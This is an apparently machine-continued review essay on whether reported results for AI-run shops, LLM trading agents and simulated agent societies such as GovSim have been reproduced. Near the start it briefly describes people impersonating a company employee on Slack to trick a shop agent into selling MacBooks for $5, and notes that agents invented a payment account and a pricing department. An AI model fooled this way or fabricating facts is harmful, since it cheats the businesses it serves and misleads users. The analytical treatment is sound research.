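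One incident shows how a shared scaffold can produce such a result. Andon Labs' Slack connection once showed the agents only users' names. People created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. A human reviewer blocked the purchase. Any model might have fallen for this, because the agent had no way to tell the two accounts apart. A laboratory that also showed its agent a unique identifier for each user would have prevented this trick, and might have concluded that its agent was much harder to fool.

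The evidence that models invent facts is stronger, because Claude, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b have all done it. The scaffolds came from one company, but it seems unlikely that a scaffold alone would lead three models to make up a payment account, a shopping tool and a pricing department. Models from two developers, Anthropic and Google, have over-ordered. The scaffold could more plausibly be the common cause here, for example if its stock report omits how much the business uses in a week.

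The Bottleneck Labs studies are the most independent in the table but the least relevant to the original findings. Their agents had no shop, no stock and hardly any customers, so nobody could press them for a discount. The studies confirm only that agents can spend money without earning any, and most people would probably do the same in that setting.

The number of articles about a fault does not indicate how often it occurred. Many outlets reported Mona's order of 120 eggs, but they were all describing the same order. Strange purchases also make better stories than correct bread orders, so coverage of the café cannot show what share of Mona's orders went wrong. Andon Labs could calculate that share from its records, which would allow a comparison with the share at a second café.

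### How much of the improvement came from the models?

Project Vend became profitable after Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed the model and much else. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks on price and delivery time, which came from the prompt and the research tools, to be among the most effective changes. Clothius made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver to etch logos, a change unrelated to the model's intelligence. Payment links also protected Claudius from customers who ordered goods and did not pay, regardless of which model was used.

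The fall in discounts has even more possible causes. It followed the arrival of Seymour Cash, but Anthropic also partly credits better prompts and employees growing tired of asking. If customers made half as many requests and the agent granted the same share of them, the number of discounts would halve with no change in the agent. The giveaways in the newsroom, where people had not yet grown tired of asking, support this explanation.

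A better model probably helped. In Vending-Bench 2, where all models run in the same simulation, newer Claude models earn more than older ones. To find out how much the model contributed in a real shop, Andon Labs would have needed four shops, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new tools. Outsiders can no longer run the two shops that use the old model, Sonnet 3.7, because Anthropic has retired it. They could still test a current model with each set of tools to measure how much difference the tools make for that model.

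It is also too early to say that anyone fixed the identity confusion. Anthropic mentions no repeat in its second account, but one episode in one month is too little evidence to estimate how often to expect another. If such episodes occurred once in 20 months on average, a given month would have about a 5% chance of including at least one. The first month could therefore have been unlucky, and many months without an episode could follow even if the agent had not improved.

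Running parallel copies would help with both problems, and Anthropic has already done this for a market, though not for a shop. In *Project Deal*, an experiment in which agents traded employees' belongings, two of the four simultaneous versions used Claude Opus 4.5 for every participant, so any difference between those two must come from something other than the choice of model, such as chance or the order in which agents acted. Only one of the four versions led to a real exchange of goods, so the other three cost little more than the computing. Copying a shop would cost more, because each copy needs its own fridge and customers.

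## Have the profits reported for trading agents been reproduced?

Trading agents are easier to re-test than AI-run shops, because anyone with saved prices can run a backtest without premises or customers. Several teams have done so, and their results mostly weaken the original claims. Profits were smaller in reruns than first reported, and when tests covered longer periods and more stocks, the agents usually did worse than an investor who bought shares and kept them. Some of the original tests were also flawed, which is a separate problem from failing to replicate.

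### What a trading profit has to beat

An agent that gains 10% in a year when the market gains 15% has done worse than an index fund, which holds the whole market. Its return relative to the market is −5 percentage points. Even a positive figure is weak evidence of skill, because an agent can beat a rising market just by taking more risk.

The Sharpe ratio adjusts for risk. For daily returns it is

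Sharpe ratio = (R̄ − R_f) / σ × √252,

where R̄ is the average daily return, R_f is the daily return on a safe investment, σ is the standard deviation of the daily returns, and 252 is roughly the number of trading days in a year. An agent that earns 12% a year when a safe investment pays 3%, with a yearly standard deviation of 18%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

A regression can separate skill from exposure to the market:

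R_agent − R_f = α + β(R_market − R_f) + ε.

Beta (β) measures exposure, so an agent that keeps half its money in typical shares and half in cash has a beta of about 0.5. Alpha (α) is the average return that this exposure doesn't explain, and ε is the remaining noise.

Short tests measure trading performance imprecisely. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√T for a test of T years, so the 95% margin is about ±2 after one year and ±2.8 after six months. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) found similar uncertainty for real agents, with a typical interval 3.9 wide for a run of about a year. By the 1/√T formula, a test would need about 31 years to have an 80% chance of detecting a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

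### How a backtest lets in the future

A language model's training data may cover the period in which it is supposed to be trading. Suppose an agent in a backtest set in January 2023 has to decide whether to buy Nvidia shares. If the model's training data run to the end of that year, they probably include articles about how far the shares rose, so the agent can recall the rise instead of predicting it. Hiding later news from the agent doesn't prevent this, because the information is already in the model's weights.

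Misdated news is a second leak. Many companies publish their results after the stock exchange has closed. If a backtest matches headlines to prices by calendar date, it pairs a headline from 16:05 with that day's 16:00 closing price, and the agent can buy at a price set before the news came out.

Wang measured the effect with a simple trading rule that uses no language model. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports better-than-expected results or a raised outlook, and bets against it after the opposite. When headlines were matched to prices by calendar date and trades were priced from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. When headlines were matched by publication time and trades started at the next opening price, it lost 6.7. The difference comes from the 178 headlines published after the close, which earned 103.0 basis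 points per trade under the first method and lost 8.3 under the second. If each of these headlines led to one trade, the other 266 trades lost about 16 basis points on average, even in the flawed first backtest.

### FinMem and FinAgent over two decades

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, re-tested two agents whose code is public. FinMem gives a model a layered memory of past events, and FinAgent adds tools and chart reading. The team started with October 2022 to April 2023, the period of FinMem's reported success. The table shows FinMem's Sharpe ratios.

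| Stock | Reported | Rerun with GPT-4o mini | Rerun with GPT-4o | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Netflix | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Amazon | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 | −0.46 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The original agent beat buying and holding on all four stocks. The rerun with GPT-4o mini did so on three, and the rerun with GPT-4o did so only on Tesla. The reruns partly reproduced the Tesla result. Both made money while the share price fell by a fifth, but they returned 19.9% and 5.3%, compared with the reported 61.8%.

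These were not exact reproductions. FinMem dates from 2023, before GPT-4o existed, so the rerun used a different model. The earlier studies also did not state the risk-free interest rate or the trading costs, so Li, Kim and colleagues had to assume both. The interest rate makes little difference. At the volatility of the GPT-4o mini rerun, a rate of 3% instead of zero lowers the Sharpe ratio on Tesla by only about 0.06. The change of model and chance variation between runs are more likely to explain the different results.

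Li, Kim and colleagues also argue that a slightly longer test can reverse the result. They cite figures from the developers of FinCon, a rival agent, in which FinMem returned −22.0% on Microsoft over a period two months longer, compared with the reported +23.3%. The extra months can't be the whole explanation, because the agent would have had to lose 37% in those two months while Microsoft shares rose about 9%. That is hardly possible for an agent that only holds the share or cash. FinMem probably also made different decisions over the original months when FinCon's developers ran it. This is still a failure to reproduce the result, but it is more evidence of variation between runs or setups than of the effect of a longer test.

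The main re-test covered 2004 to 2024. To avoid picking stocks already known to have done well, the team chose new ones each year from the companies then in the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market. With five stocks picked at random each year, 91 in total, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year (Sharpe ratio 0.32), FinAgent 4.5% (0.09) and FinMem −0.1% (−0.25).

FinAgent did better with stocks that had recently risen the most. It returned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for buying and holding, although its average Sharpe ratio was lower (0.10 against 0.38). A few very large gains can produce this pattern because they raise an average return much more than an average Sharpe ratio. FinAgent's alpha on these stocks was 6.6% a year (p = 0.35). Li, Kim and colleagues treat the absence of any significant alpha as a lack of skill, but an estimate this noisy is compatible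 with either a large real advantage or none.

The training data for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini probably covered most of these years. As the team points out, this leak should have helped the agents, so their poor results are harder to excuse.

### Before and after the training cutoff

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents' profits disappear when they trade in a period that the model's training data doesn't cover. It ran five agents, all using GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded NASDAQ-100 stocks in two half-year periods with similar market returns, one in mid-2021 (+13.79%) and one in late 2024 (+13.35%).

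All five agents did worse in the later period. Their Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62%, and their total returns fell by 50% to 72%. The Sharpe ratio of TradingAgents, a system of several cooperating agents, fell by 55.68%, so a ratio of 2 would have become about 0.89. *Profit Mirage* describes the returns as collapsing to "a statistical zero", which overstates these results, since the agents kept 28% to 50% of their returns.

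Two periods with similar market returns can still differ in how easy they are to trade, because different stocks may have led the rise or prices may have swung more sharply in one of them. All five agents also used the same model in the same two periods, so their five declines amount to little more than one comparison. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that a decline after the cutoff can't by itself prove memorisation, because market conditions changed too. Adding a model trained on text from 2024 would help, because if memory produced the profits, that model should do well in both periods and GPT-4o only in the first.

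Li, Zeng and colleagues have better evidence that memorisation can inflate a score. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on financial data from 2020 to 2022 and tested it on the first half of 2022. Its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.2%, but fell by about a fifth on unseen data. This doesn't show how much GPT-4o gained from its ordinary training, where stock prices were a tiny part of the text.

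In another experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing prices with a random series. FinMem's predictions stayed the same in 82% of cases and TradingAgents' in 69%. The team attributes this to memory, but an agent that recommends buying in almost every situation would also rarely change its predictions. The team also has an interest in that explanation because it offers its own agent as a remedy.

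Two other findings suggest that remembering a period is not enough to profit from it. FinMem and FinAgent performed poorly over two decades that their models had probably read about. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 20-day windows of 2022, and the model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training cutoff. Yet its forecasts were no better with the companies' real names than with aliases. Training data can therefore leak information about the future into a backtest, but it is uncertain how much of the published profits came from this.

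### Market exposure in place of skill

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, removes the news leak by showing each headline only after its publication time and filling orders at the next day's opening price. To check for other leaks, the software replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replays the run. If anything the agent saw before that day changes, future information has leaked in. At first, the check missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. After Wang moved the chosen days to days on which the agent made decisions, it caught all 48 leaks he had planted.

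Wang ran six models in three periods. The table gives average returns in percent for runs in which the agents saw aliases instead of company names.

| Trader | 2026 (rising) | 2022 (falling) | 2020 (crash and rebound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
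| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |

All six models beat the market in 2022, but only because they kept more than half their money out of shares. Wang split the returns into alpha and exposure to four factors: the market, company size, growth stocks and recent winners. In the median run, exposure to these factors accounted for 78% of the return, counting each component by its absolute size. None of the 91 runs, including those with real names, had a significant alpha.

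That last result is less decisive than it sounds, because the alpha of a single run typically had a standard error of 7.2% a year. An agent with a true alpha of 10% a year would usually have missed statistical significance. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. If these agents had a positive alpha as a group, it was probably very small.

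Wang also compared each trade with a purchase or sale of a random stock from the same sector on the same day. An agent without skill would average the 50th percentile, and the runs averaged the 54th. Removing the headlines changed the return by −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7, so reading the news did not measurably help the agents.

These results count against the general claim that a model reading public prices and news can beat the market. They don't directly re-test FinMem or TradingAgents, because Wang's agents had no tools or long-term memory. The benchmark also has a single author, who tested small and mid-size models on 56 companies chosen because they are large today. Choosing companies this way inflates the returns of any strategy that held shares in 2020, which is one reason the trend-following rule did so well.

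### Alpha Arena

Models in a live trading contest can't have seen future prices, because nobody knows them yet. The research firm Nof1 runs the best-known example, Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* examines whether a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. In the first season, which began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days, six models received $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrencies using only numerical data. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the closing balances that Nof1's founder shared.

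| Model | Closing balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% |

Reports differ even on these balances. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports the same gain for Qwen but a loss of over 62% for GPT-5. Coinlive's *China’s AI Bot Crushes American Built ChatGPT in Crypto Trading Contest*, which uses data from CoinGlass, reports a gain of only 7.5% for Qwen and losses for every other model. The accounts have the same models in first and last place, but differ on whether DeepSeek made a profit.

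Press reports presented the outcome as a victory of Chinese models over American ones. If the final order had been random, the two Chinese models would have had a 1 in 15 chance of taking the first two places. The chance of some equally striking pattern was higher, because reporters could also have written about a victory for open-weight models or for small companies.

All six accounts also faced the same 17 days of prices, so the season is a single sample of market conditions, and the ranking may reflect little more than which models had bet on the direction prices took. The order could change even within those days. According to ForkLog, DeepSeek led at one point with a profit of more than $13,000.

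The second round started in late November with US stocks instead of cryptocurrencies. ForkLog reports that it added news, let the models use memory, and brought in Kimi 2 and Grok 4.2. It also had several modes, including one that stressed preserving capital and one that let models see their rivals' results. Grok 4.2 seems to have won. This is little evidence of whether the first ranking persists, because the winner had not taken part before and nearly everything else had changed. Even with the same six models and rules, two rankings would have to agree almost perfectly (a rank correlation of about 0.89) before chance became an unlikely explanation.

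The same six models traded in all three of Wang's periods, which allows a rough test of whether their rankings persist. The rank correlations between the periods, calculated from his results table, are −0.09, 0.37 and −0.14. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, second and first, which may reflect a real difference, but GPT-5.6 Luna was second in 2026 and last in 2020. Each Claude model had only one such run per period. When Wang reran a model and changed nothing but the seed, its return typically moved by 5.2 points, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

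Nof1 apparently recognises most of these limits. *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* reports that the firm called the season exploratory and warned against treating it as a definitive ranking. It also describes differences in trading style, such as GPT-5 and Gemini frequently reversing their positions. These differences may be easier to replicate than the ranking, because an account makes many trades in a season but has only one final balance.

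### What published studies leave out

Xu and colleagues checked 18 studies of trading agents for six threats to their conclusions. None fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of stocks, trading costs, or the selection of the best configuration. Of the 16 studies to which memory was relevant, 11 reported nothing about it. Eight of the ten studies with real prices and fully dated tests did not test an agent for a full year without a break. The reviewers chose their sample by hand and graded only what each paper reports, so the counts don't show how many of the profits are wrong.

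Some of the omissions could clearly affect a result. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting by looking at which one earned the most during the test. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents on five stocks over one year, in which costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

Choosing the best of many attempts is a particular danger with agents, because they can try dozens of strategies before anyone sees a result. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, corrects for this with the deflated Sharpe ratio, which tests a strategy against the best result that luck alone would be expected to produce. For *N* strategies with no real advantage, that best result is about

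√V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))],

where *V* is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, γ ≈ 0.577, e ≈ 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a bell curve. If the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of ten worthless strategies should reach about 0.8 and the best of a hundred about 1.3. A paper that reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.3 without saying how many strategies its agent tried therefore gives readers no way to judge it.

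Gencay had two models search for trading strategies, with up to a hundred candidates per search, and tested the results on years the search had not used. After a statistical correction, no strategy found by a model passed, although holding the market did. The correction doesn't detect leaks, so a strategy that Gencay deliberately allowed to see future prices passed easily, with a Sharpe ratio of 35. According to Gencay, Yao and Zheng audited 30 studies and found that researchers describe the design of their agents more consistently than the assumptions behind their tests.

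### Failed replications, corrected tests and changing markets

Wang's headline rule shows why a flawed test should be distinguished from a failed replication. Anyone who joins the same headlines to the same prices by calendar date will get 32.0 basis points, but nobody could have earned that profit. Joining the headlines by publication time corrects the test, so the claim can be rejected without new data.

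The rerun of FinMem on its original dates is closer to a failed replication. The same agent design traded the same stocks in the same months and earned much less, although it used a different model. The twenty-year backtests test a broader claim. FinMem could have earned the profits it reported for 2022 and 2023 and still have lagged behind the market over two decades, in which case the original report would be accurate but a poor guide for investors.

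A trading agent may work in some market conditions and not in others, and a long average would hide the years in which it is useful. Li, Kim and colleagues looked for such conditions by grouping calendar years according to the S&P 500's return. In years when the index gained at least 20%, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, FinAgent 0.12 and FinMem −0.19. In years when it lost at least 20%, the figures were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97. The index lost slightly less than 20% in 2022, so the figures for falling markets seem to rest on 2008 alone, and the agents might do better in another crash.

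An agent's apparent advantage in falling markets may also come from holding cash. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least half its money in cash, which raised its return by 24.3 points in 2022 but lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020. A fair test would therefore compare each agent with a portfolio of randomly chosen stocks and the same share of cash.

Investors also have to be able to recognise the conditions at the time. Nobody knows in March whether the year will end 20% down, so "works in bear markets" is useless to an investor unless the agent's developers supply a rule for identifying a bear market, such as the index trading below its average of the past 200 days. The developers would have to fix the rule before the test and apply it to several separate episodes after the model's training cutoff.

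FinAgent's 6.6% alpha on recently rising stocks would be a good result for such a test. A second team could choose stocks by the same rule in a market outside the United States and run the agent several times with a model trained before the test period. An alpha near zero, measured precisely enough to exclude 6.6%, would count against the defence. A loss in a year when recent winners did badly would not count against it if the agent still did better than holding the same stocks.

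## Have the findings of agent villages and simulated societies been reproduced?

Outside teams have rerun two simulated societies, a fishing community called GovSim and a six-party negotiation. They reproduced most of the original numbers, but further tests weakened the conclusions first drawn from them. Hardly any outside teams have repeated experiments with larger societies that run for weeks or months.

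### The GovSim fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim to test whether agents can share a resource without destroying it. In its fishery, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals the catches, the agents discuss them in a group chat, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months.

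When the lake is full, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If each agent takes 15 tons, the remaining 25 double to only 50, and the agents must then cut their catches to five tons each to stop the decline. If each takes 20, the first catch empties the lake before the agents have their first conversation.

GovSim's two other scenarios use the same arithmetic, but shepherds share a pasture in one and factory owners share a river in the other. Piatti and colleagues ran each of 15 models five times per scenario at temperature zero, and made two claims that others have since tested. The first was that only the most powerful models ever sustain the resource. The best, GPT-4o, did so in eight of its 15 runs.

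The second claim concerns universalization, a principle from moral philosophy under which people ask "What if everybody does that?" before they act. The researchers warned each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This lengthened survival by four months on average.

The first claim combines the three scenarios, although the models' results differed greatly from one scenario to another. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 months for the five models that ever succeeded.

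| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4-turbo never failed in the fishery but never succeeded on the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to think only about fish, while shepherds have to think about both sheep and grass. Claude 3 Opus doesn't fit this explanation, since it did at least as well on the pasture as in the fishery.

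### The first rerun

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) tested both claims in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. The four students at the University of Amsterdam had about 70 hours of computing time, so they ran only the fishery scenario, with three runs per setup instead of five. The public code relied on outdated software, and its configuration files did not work until the original team repaired them at the students' request. The students paid for the commercial models themselves, at up to $6.60 per run.

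Without the universalization sentence, all eight models that both teams tested had the same outcome as before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted 12 months in every run, and the other six collapsed early. The table shows how many months those six survived on average in each version of the experiment. The last column is for a new scenario the students designed, in which agents have to remove rubbish from a shared house.

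| Model | Fishery, original | Fishery, rerun | With universalization, original | With universalization, rerun | Rubbish scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | Not tested |

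The agreement on all eight models is weaker evidence than it seems, because each of them had survived either every time or never in the original fishery. Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-110B and GPT-4 had mixed records, so their results were the most likely to change, but the rerun included none of them. Curvo and colleagues left out the Claude models because of their cost and Qwen-110B because of its size. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o also did best in the fishery, and a team that ran only the pasture scenario would probably have seen GPT-4-turbo fail.

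Three runs are also very few, since three successes out of three are compatible with a true survival rate as low as 37%. Adding the original five runs raises that lower limit to 69% if the runs are independent.

The rerun is good evidence of which of these models fail, but not of how badly they fail, because its detailed measurements match the original study less closely than its outcomes do. In the original study, 39% of the catches by Llama-3-70B agents exceeded the sustainable limit, compared with 100% in the rerun. Curvo and colleagues also report that Llama-2-7B agents caught 30 tons each on average, although their lake collapsed after one month. Five agents can't average more than 20 tons each from a lake of 100 tons, so the figure is either an error or the result of a different calculation.

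The universalization sentence again helped four of the six weak models, but not the two Llama-2 models. The size of the benefit is less certain. With the sentence, Llama-3-8B survived the full year in one of five original runs but in all three reruns, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.14).

### Rubbish instead of fish

In the students' own scenario, the agents share a house where rubbish accumulates, and removing it takes time. If the rubbish reaches the maximum of 100 units, the house becomes unlivable. Curvo and colleagues describe this scenario as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, with a harmful resource instead of a valuable one.

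Eight of the models tested in the house had failed in the fishery. Five of these survived every house run: Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini. The study's text also counts Llama-2-7B as a success, but its results table shows the model lasted the full year in only about a third of its runs. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B failed.

The original fishery results remain valid, because those models did empty the lake. But the general claim that only the strongest models can sustain a shared resource is wrong, because a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did so in the house scenario. The claim therefore needs to specify which scenario it covers.

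Curvo and colleagues attribute the improvement to loss aversion, the tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain. They also noticed that agents in the house discussed taking turns, which agents in the fishery never did, perhaps because people often rotate household chores and the models' training data included descriptions of this.

A simpler explanation may be that the models pick large numbers without thinking ahead. The agent chooses a number in both scenarios, but a high number is dangerous in the fishery and safe in the house. Such a model would therefore destroy the lake but keep the house clean, even if it had no aversion to losses. Asking agents how many tons to leave in the lake would help separate these explanations. If the weak models then survived, their success in the house would be little evidence of cooperation.

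### One overfisher in the group

Both teams also examined how one greedy member affects a group. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted a year fell from 53% to 33%.

Curvo and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in the fishery, without giving any agent such instructions. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived the full year in every run. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted 3.7 months on average, although groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents always survived.

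The students emphasise that GPT-4o-mini reduced its catch after the others objected, which they see as evidence that strong models can improve the behaviour of weak ones. The transcripts support this, but the improvement often came too late, because the weak agents had already overfished in the first month. In both experiments, one overfisher could ruin a group that would otherwise have sustained itself. Because the experiments used different models and produced the overfisher in different ways, together they support this finding better than a second run of either one would have.

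### The second rerun

Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, reran GovSim with small, recent open-weight models and reached a different conclusion about the first claim. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B sustained the resource, whereas in both earlier studies the fishery had collapsed within two months with Llama-3-70B, a model five times as large.

The original claim was that only "the largest and most powerful" models succeed, and in early 2024 the largest models were generally also the most powerful. The new result suggests that a model evidently doesn't need to be large, but it may need to be capable, because the 14B model learned from the outputs of a much larger reasoning model and is probably better at planning than Llama-3-70B. Silverio et al.'s result therefore contradicts the claim about size but is consistent with what Piatti and colleagues observed in the models of their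 time.

Silverio et al.'s result on universalization is more damaging. The added sentence improved performance again, but they conclude that most of the improvement came from the number in it, which tells agents the sustainable limit so they don't have to calculate it. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than prompts that appealed only to an ethical principle.

The original study offers some support for this reading. Piatti and colleagues separately tested how well each model could calculate the sustainable limit when it had to predict the other agents' catches. Accuracy on that test explained 82% of the variation in survival between models. If weak models fail mainly because they can't do this calculation, a prompt that supplies the answer should help them whether or not it mentions the other agents.

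Three teams have now observed the effect of the one sentence, so that part of the second claim holds, but the claim is doubtful as a statement about moral reasoning. A developer who told agents only to consider what would happen if everybody did the same would probably get a smaller benefit than the 2024 paper suggests.

Other researchers now use GovSim to study new questions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests how relationships between agents affect the fishery, with groups of three or five, four other models and five runs per condition. It also sets the temperature to 0.8 instead of zero. With so many changes, a different survival rate would not be evidence against the original result.

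### A negotiation that one agent can manage alone

Piatti and colleagues also reported that agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk to each other. Neither rerun was meant to test this claim. In the negotiation benchmark, however, the most important result came from removing communication.

Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023). Six agents represent parties with an interest in a new sports complex, such as its developer and an environmental league. They negotiate over five issues, each with three to five options. Every party has a secret score for each option and a minimum total it will accept. The developer proposes the final deal, which succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the developer and one other party with a veto.

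García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) tested five claims with ten games per model in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*. The original repository lacked the exact prompts for one experiment, so the team had to infer them from the available prompts. The team also found a bug in the code that counts acceptable deals.

| Original claim | Verdict of García and colleagues | Main evidence |
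|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models are slightly behind the best closed ones | Upheld | Llama 3.3 70B reached a deal in 70% of games, GPT-4o mini in 80% |
| Models with up to 8 billion parameters can't follow the format | Upheld for open-weight models | Qwen2.5 1.5B failed to complete 60% of games |
| Prompts that set out reasoning steps help | Upheld | 70–80% success with such steps, 30% without |
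| One party's gain need not be another's loss | Upheld technically | Among acceptable deals, a gain for one party nearly always costs another |
| The game measures cooperation, communication and negotiation | Rejected | One agent alone did as well as six |

The support for the first verdict is weak, since it rests on a difference of one game in ten. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception to the second, as it reached a deal in 44% of its games, slightly more than the much larger Llama 3.0 70B. The evidence that reasoning steps help is better, since all five prompts that included some steps did far better than the one without any.

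To test the last claim, García and colleagues let the developer's agent propose a deal without hearing from anyone. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded in 90% of games with one attempt at reasoning and 80% with six. The full negotiation also succeeded in 80%. The agent can do this alone because it can guess the other parties' preferences from the game's public description. If it reads about an "Environmental League" worried about dolphins, for example, it can guess which options the league will reject. The other parties also have little power, because the software automatically accepts on their behalf any deal that reaches their minimum.

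A high score is not evidence of negotiating skill, because a lone agent can earn the same score without negotiating, though the six agents may still have negotiated. García and colleagues did not test a lone agent on the adversarial versions, in which one party tries to sabotage the deal and needs to talk to do so. The published version of their paper, which adds GPT-4, claims only that a single agent does comparably well "in many scenarios".

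A separate team reached a compatible conclusion. Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, agree that the benchmark is complex, as its creators intended, but find comparisons between models ambiguous. They also criticise the test of which prompt steps matter and the method for detecting when agents leak private information.

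García and colleagues found that this method can leak agents' private plans. Agents have to mark which part of their answer is private, and if a small model gets the marking wrong, the software shows its plans to everyone. The original check often missed these leaks because it looked for confidential scores, not plans. About 39% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B broke the format in this way. A small model may therefore negotiate badly in this game because its opponents can read its plans.

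### Conventions, or memories of conventions?

Researchers who reran GovSim and the negotiation game could expose weak explanations by changing the prompt or removing the conversation. A 2025 dispute concerns an explanation that is harder to test.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play the naming game, a standard model of how groups come to share a word. In each round, two agents each choose a name from a list and gain points if their choices match. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds. The populations still settled on a single name, and sometimes favoured one name even when individual agents had shown no preference for it. The researchers concluded that conventions can emerge among language models without central control.

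Barrie and Törnberg replied in *Emergent LLM Behaviors Are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* (2025). The naming game is well known in social science, so the models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. They present analyses in which the models identify the game's structure and recall its outcome. They argue that the agents may be reproducing a familiar outcome, and that the published results can't distinguish this from emergence.

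Ashery and colleagues agreed that contamination could spoil some experiments, but replied that it doesn't rule out genuine self-organisation. They pointed to dynamics that differed between models.

Each side is right about a different part of the result. A model that has read about the naming game may know that players end up agreeing, and may therefore repeat whichever name last worked. It can't know from that reading which name its partners will choose, so if the same model settles on different names in different runs, the interactions must have determined the choice. But such variation would not show that the agents' willingness to coordinate emerged during the game.

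A conceptual replication would test the two competing explanations better than rerunning the original code in another laboratory, because both predict the same outcome for a rerun. It would use a coordination problem whose usual solution does not appear in the training data. For example, the rules could reward agents for matching their partner's choice from two rounds earlier, a pattern that no published game has used. If populations still converged, memory of the naming game would be a much weaker explanation.

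### Smallville and the AI Village

The best-known simulated society is Smallville, a virtual town of 25 agents that Park and colleagues described in *Generative Agents* (2023). The researchers gave one agent the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the agents passed on the invitation, and five of them turned up at the right time and place.

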